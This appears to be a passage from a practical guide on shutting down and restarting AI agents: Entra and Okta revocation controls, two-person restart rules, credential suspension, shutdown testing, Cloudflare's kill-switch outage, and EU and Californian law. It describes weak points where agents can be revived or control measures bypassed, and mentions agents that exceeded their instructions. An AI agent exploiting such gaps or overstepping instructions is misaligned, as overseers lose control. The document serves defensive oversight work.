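Even if a company can account for everything an agent left running, someone with the right permission can switch the agent back on. The company therefore has to decide who may do that. It also has to test whether its shutdown switch works before the switch is needed.

### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, a service that organisations use to manage logins, gives AI agents their own identities and divides responsibility for each agent between a sponsor and an owner. The *sponsor* is a business manager who is accountable for the agent's purpose. The *owner*, usually a developer or IT specialist, manages its settings and credentials. Either can disable the agent, after which Entra stops issuing it tokens. But a sponsor needs help from an owner or administrator to enable it again, according to Entra Diff's *Manage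 Agent Identities End User*, a page on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

Microsoft's documentation used to list "enabling and disabling" among a sponsor's powers. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) shows that Microsoft removed "enabling" in September. This may have been only a correction, because Microsoft had already stated elsewhere in an older copy of the page that owners, unlike sponsors, could re-enable an agent. A company that relies on sponsors being unable to re-enable agents should log in as a sponsor and try to re-enable one.

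Many people can stop an agent, but few can restart it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor and can have up to 100, including up to five groups whose members all have the same power. Owners are optional, and if an agent without one is stopped, only an administrator can restart it.

The rule has a weak point, because an owner can be a program. Microsoft allows this so that a service can manage agents without human help. But such a service could also re-enable an agent that a sponsor has just disabled, much as Argo CD restarts a program that an operator has stopped.

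Administrators can also block tokens for every agent identity in the organisation at once. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that some Microsoft products may then fall back to ordinary service identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may have only ordinary identities, so a block on agent identities would apparently not affect them.

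Neither method necessarily stops an agent immediately. Access tokens last an hour by default, according to Microsoft, and Entra normally rechecks its policies only when an agent requests a new token, although some critical events trigger an earlier check.

### Okta's three records

Okta, which sells a competing service, advertises a "kill switch" that can "instantly revoke all access tokens". Its support staff describe a slower process, in which an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the tokens. Existing tokens still work until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and keep a written procedure.

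An administrator in a hurry could easily miss one of the three records. Disabling the authorization server could also cut off other programs that get their tokens from it.

The result also depends on how the agent connects. If its requests pass through Okta's Agent Gateway, deactivating the agent blocks even unexpired tokens, and a reactivated agent must authenticate again, according to Okta's list of status types. But deactivation leaves the agent's credentials in place. Suppose the travel agency deactivates its assistant because someone has stolen the assistant's private key. If an administrator later reactivates the assistant without replacing the key, the thief can log in again. Okta doesn't let anyone deactivate an agent's only key, so the administrator has to add a new key, deactivate the stolen one, and then reactivate the assistant.

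### Why restoring access should be harder

People often stop an agent in a hurry and on little evidence. Leaving an agent off by mistake usually does less harm than wrongly restarting one, so it makes sense to let one person stop an agent but require more of whoever restarts it.

The person who restores an agent's access should not depend on that agent for their own work. They should record why a colleague stopped it and what has changed since. For agents that can do serious harm, a second person should agree to the restoration.

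A company can estimate whether a second approval is worth the delay. Suppose the assistant's absence costs the agency $2,000 an hour, a second approval adds four hours, and restarting a faulty assistant would cost $200,000. The delay costs $8,000, so the second approval is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a wrong restart by more than 4 percentage points (8,000 ÷ 200,000). If a wrong restart would cost only $10,000, the second approval would have to reduce that chance by more than 80 points, so one approver is enough.

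A two-person rule is also worthless if one person can remove it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) defines a test for this. Let U be a set of people or programs. U can disable a restriction if there is some sequence of steps that

- needs nobody outside U,
- removes or neutralises the restriction, and
- leaves the restricted action possible.

Suppose the agency requires two owners to approve a restart. Entra lets owners appoint other owners, so Ana, who is an owner, could appoint a service account that she controls and approve twice. The set containing only Ana passes the test, so the two-owner rule fails. The agency would also have to require two people to approve changes to the list of owners. The last condition excludes sabotage. If Ana breaks the server, she has not disabled the restriction in this sense, because the assistant can't run.

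*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger form of joint approval as part of a system that ties agents' permissions to legal contracts. Each approver supplies only one share of the credential that the action needs, so a single approval can't be enough. The paper acknowledges that tired reviewers may approve requests by reflex. Recording each approval under a person's name makes careless approvals traceable but doesn't prevent them.

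Returning access in stages limits the damage if the approvers are wrong. For the first day, the agency could let the assistant only draft itineraries. It could then let the assistant send them to staff, and later to clients. The US government used a different kind of staging when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned to the public.

### When the shutdown was the mistake

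These precautions also prolong wrongful shutdowns. A resentful sponsor, or a thief with a sponsor's login, could disable an agent in seconds, and its owner might need hours to restore it. Automatic rules can also disable agents that are still needed. According to Entra Diff, a preview policy in Entra disables agents after 90 days without activity and deletes them after 455. An agent that prepares annual accounts could be disabled when the accountants need it, unless its owner acts on the warning Entra sends after 60 days.

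Deleting an agent identity is worse than disabling it because Microsoft permanently removes deleted identities after 30 days. If someone deletes a *blueprint*, the template from which a company makes similar agents, Entra also deletes the agents made from it. Once it has, an administrator who restores the blueprint must also restore each agent separately. At two minutes each, restoring 250 agents without a script would take more than eight hours. A company could reasonably let any sponsor disable an agent but require a second person for deletions, since disabling is enough to stop new tokens.

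Time limits can help if they apply to the review. At OpenAI, when an AI monitor reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. They must pause it even if they haven't reached a conclusion by then, though the agent may apparently keep working in the meantime.

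A company could set a similar deadline for reviewing a shutdown, such as requiring a second person to examine every emergency stop within four hours. If the deadline passes, it is safer to leave the agent off and pass the case to someone more senior. If the agent restarted automatically, an attacker could bring it back just by keeping the reviewers busy. An automatic restart with reduced permissions may be acceptable for an agent that can do little harm.

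Blycha and colleagues would let contracts grant a notice period before revocation takes effect, so that the agent's operator can fix the problem. Such notice suits a dispute over fees but not an agent that is deleting files. Blycha and colleagues also suggest narrowing an agent's permissions where stopping it completely would cause serious loss. An emergency reviewer could similarly restore only the function that people urgently need. In the agency's case, the reviewer might let the assistant rebook stranded travellers but not take new orders.

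### Lifting a suspension or issuing a new credential

An administrator can restore an agent's access by lifting the suspension on its old credential or by issuing a new credential. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for networks of agents that different organisations run, treats these as separate acts and does not allow the directories that list agents to reactivate one on their own.

Under the Bitstring Status List, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the issuer of a credential can reverse a suspension but not a revocation, so an agent with a revoked credential needs a new one. The issuer publishes a string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position, and changes a credential's zero to a one to mark it as suspended or revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's digital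 wallet check such a list before presenting a credential.

| | Lifting the suspension | Revoking the old credential and issuing a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpired tokens from before | May work again | Stay invalid where services check the revocation |
| Someone who stole the old key | Can use it again | Needs to steal the new one |
| Helpers with tokens from the agent | May regain access | Need new tokens |
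| Audit record | Continues under one credential | Continues only if the log links the two credentials |

Suppose the assistant receives a one-hour token at 11:50. An administrator suspends the assistant at 12:00 and lifts the suspension at 12:20. A thief who copied the token can then use it until 12:50. If the suspension had lasted until 13:00, every token issued before it would have expired. With the five-minute tokens that the wallet proposal suggests, it would have had to last only until 12:05. Raising the agent's epoch at the suspension would avoid the wait, provided every service has a fence.

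Replacing a stolen credential is safer than restoring it, but lifting the suspension is simpler if the alarm was false. Some software always replaces credentials. Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new ones at every restart and invalidates the old ones.

The log should keep the same identity for the agent throughout. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) separates an agent's lasting identity from the running copy, so that a restarted agent keeps its authority and its history. A company that uses such a design has to revoke the identity, because if it stops only the running copy, the next copy inherits the same authority. If the company gave the agent a new identity instead, the agent's record would start empty, like that of a banned user who opens a second account.

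Blycha and colleagues propose recording separately when an agent's authority ended and when the agent actually stopped. The difference between the two times shows how long the agent acted without authority. For a restoration, the log should also include who approved it, the reason, and any limits on the returned access.

### Testing with the revoked identity

A console that lists an agent as disabled doesn't prove that the shutdown works. The company has to send requests from outside with the disabled identity and see whether services refuse them. The travel agency could proceed like this:

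1. It creates two test agents with the same permissions as the assistant.
2. Both obtain tokens, put a job in the queue and start a helper.
3. An administrator disables one of them.
4. From a computer outside the agency's network, a tester uses both identities to request new tokens and to call the mail provider with the old ones, by every known route.
5. The tester continues until the longest-lived token should have expired, which with Entra's defaults takes over an hour.
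6. Someone logged in as a sponsor tries to enable the disabled agent.

The active agent serves as a control. If the mail provider refuses both the revoked agent and the active one, the provider may be down, so the refusals are not evidence that the revocation worked.

Even after a run of refusals, some servers may not have received the revocation. If all of n independent requests fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that the share of requests that would succeed is below 3/n. After 300 refusals, the limit is 1%. Requests that all reach the same server aren't independent, so the tester should vary the requests' location and route.

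Test agents can't reveal a forgotten permission that only the real assistant had. The agency should therefore also test the real revoked identity with a harmless request, such as reading an empty mailbox. It has to store the revoked identity's credential securely, because anyone who steals it could use it if the revocation ever fails.

A shutdown that passes one test can still fail later, because changes to a system can bring back old permissions or functions, as Knight's update and Cassandra's returning computers show. The agency should repeat the probe after every deployment and on a schedule between deployments. A daily probe could leave a revived agent unnoticed for 24 hours, while one run every five minutes would normally find it within five minutes. After restoring a backup, engineers should reapply any revocations made since the backup and run the probe before they reconnect the system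 to the outside.

A rehearsal also has to include the staff, on a day when the usual administrator is away. It should measure the time from the decision to shut down to the last request that any service accepts. Staff who use Okta would find out whether they remember all three records. Microsoft recommends first running its organisation-wide block in "report-only" mode, which shows what the policy would affect but blocks nothing, so a company using the block still has to test real enforcement on a small group of agents.

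### Cloudflare's emergency switch

A switch that has been tested on one kind of shutdown may still fail on another. On 5 December 2025, an emergency switch at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, caused an outage for customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served.

Cloudflare (2025) was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers used a *kill switch*, which disables individual firewall rules, to turn the tool off. The switch had worked in earlier incidents, and they followed the standard procedure.

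This time the rule was an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. Nobody had used the switch on such a rule before. The software correctly skipped the rule, but later code still tried to read the rule's results. There were none, so the program failed and returned an error page instead of the website.

Cloudflare was introducing the larger size gradually, but the kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. The change went out at 8:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 8:48. Automatic alerts followed at 8:50. Engineers reversed the change at 9:11, and all traffic had recovered by 9:12. The fault had been in an older version of Cloudflare's software for years, and only customers using that version with a particular set of rules lost service.

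The switch did turn off the test rules, so a drill that checked only for that would have passed. A drill also has to check that everything else still works, and it has to cover each kind of rule or agent that the switch can disable.

Cloudflare could also have tried the change on a few servers first. When a change revokes access, a one-minute trial gives an intruder another minute on the remaining servers. That delay is often acceptable to avoid a general outage, but it may not be if the intruder is already copying data. The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) still supports kill switches, because engineers facing unexpected behaviour benefit from more ways to change a running system.

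Cloudflare's planned remedies include falling back to a "known-good state" when a configuration file is faulty. If a company manages access through such a file, the last good version may be older than the latest revocation, and falling back to it would let the revoked user or agent in again. Keeping revocations in a separate list that no fallback can replace would avoid this.

### What the law requires

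The European Union's AI Act contains several duties to stop or withdraw AI systems. The strictest apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit assessment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

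| Article | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | High-risk systems must let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, so that they halt in a safe state | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Providers who have reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate | December 2027 or August 2028 |
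| 26 | Organisations using a high-risk system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79 | National authorities can order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that presents such a risk and breaks the Act | August 2026 |

None of these articles sets a minimum duration for a shutdown or requires a second person to approve a restart. Article 14 requires a way to halt the system but has no rule on what may restart it. A regulator could object that a system that restarts itself a minute later is hardly under effective human oversight, but that objection would rely on an interpretation of the article's purpose.

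Articles 20 and 79 come closer to requiring a durable revocation. A provider can't lawfully put a system back on the market while it still breaks the Act, so returning it by accident would be a new breach. But the provider may bring the system back once the fault is fixed and the system complies, no matter who makes that decision.

California's SB 1047, the best-known proposal for a shutdown duty in US state law, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered only models and copies under the developer's control, and it defined a full shutdown as ceasing operation, without a rule on restarting. SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require a shutdown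 switch.

General law may still make a switch necessary. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to revoke its authority, because agents have already exceeded their instructions in public incidents. This is their reading of negligence law, not a specific statutory duty.

Blycha and colleagues also point out that switching an agent off doesn't always end its owner's obligations. Under the common law of agency, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to people who deal with it in good faith and haven't heard that its authority has ended. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who didn't know of the insanity. If courts treat AI agents similarly, the travel agency might have to pay for a room that its assistant booked after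 the shutdown. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose sending each revocation to the companies the agent deals with and logging when it reaches them. A contract could make that message count as notice, but whether an entry in a public register would bind anyone outside the contract depends on legislation.
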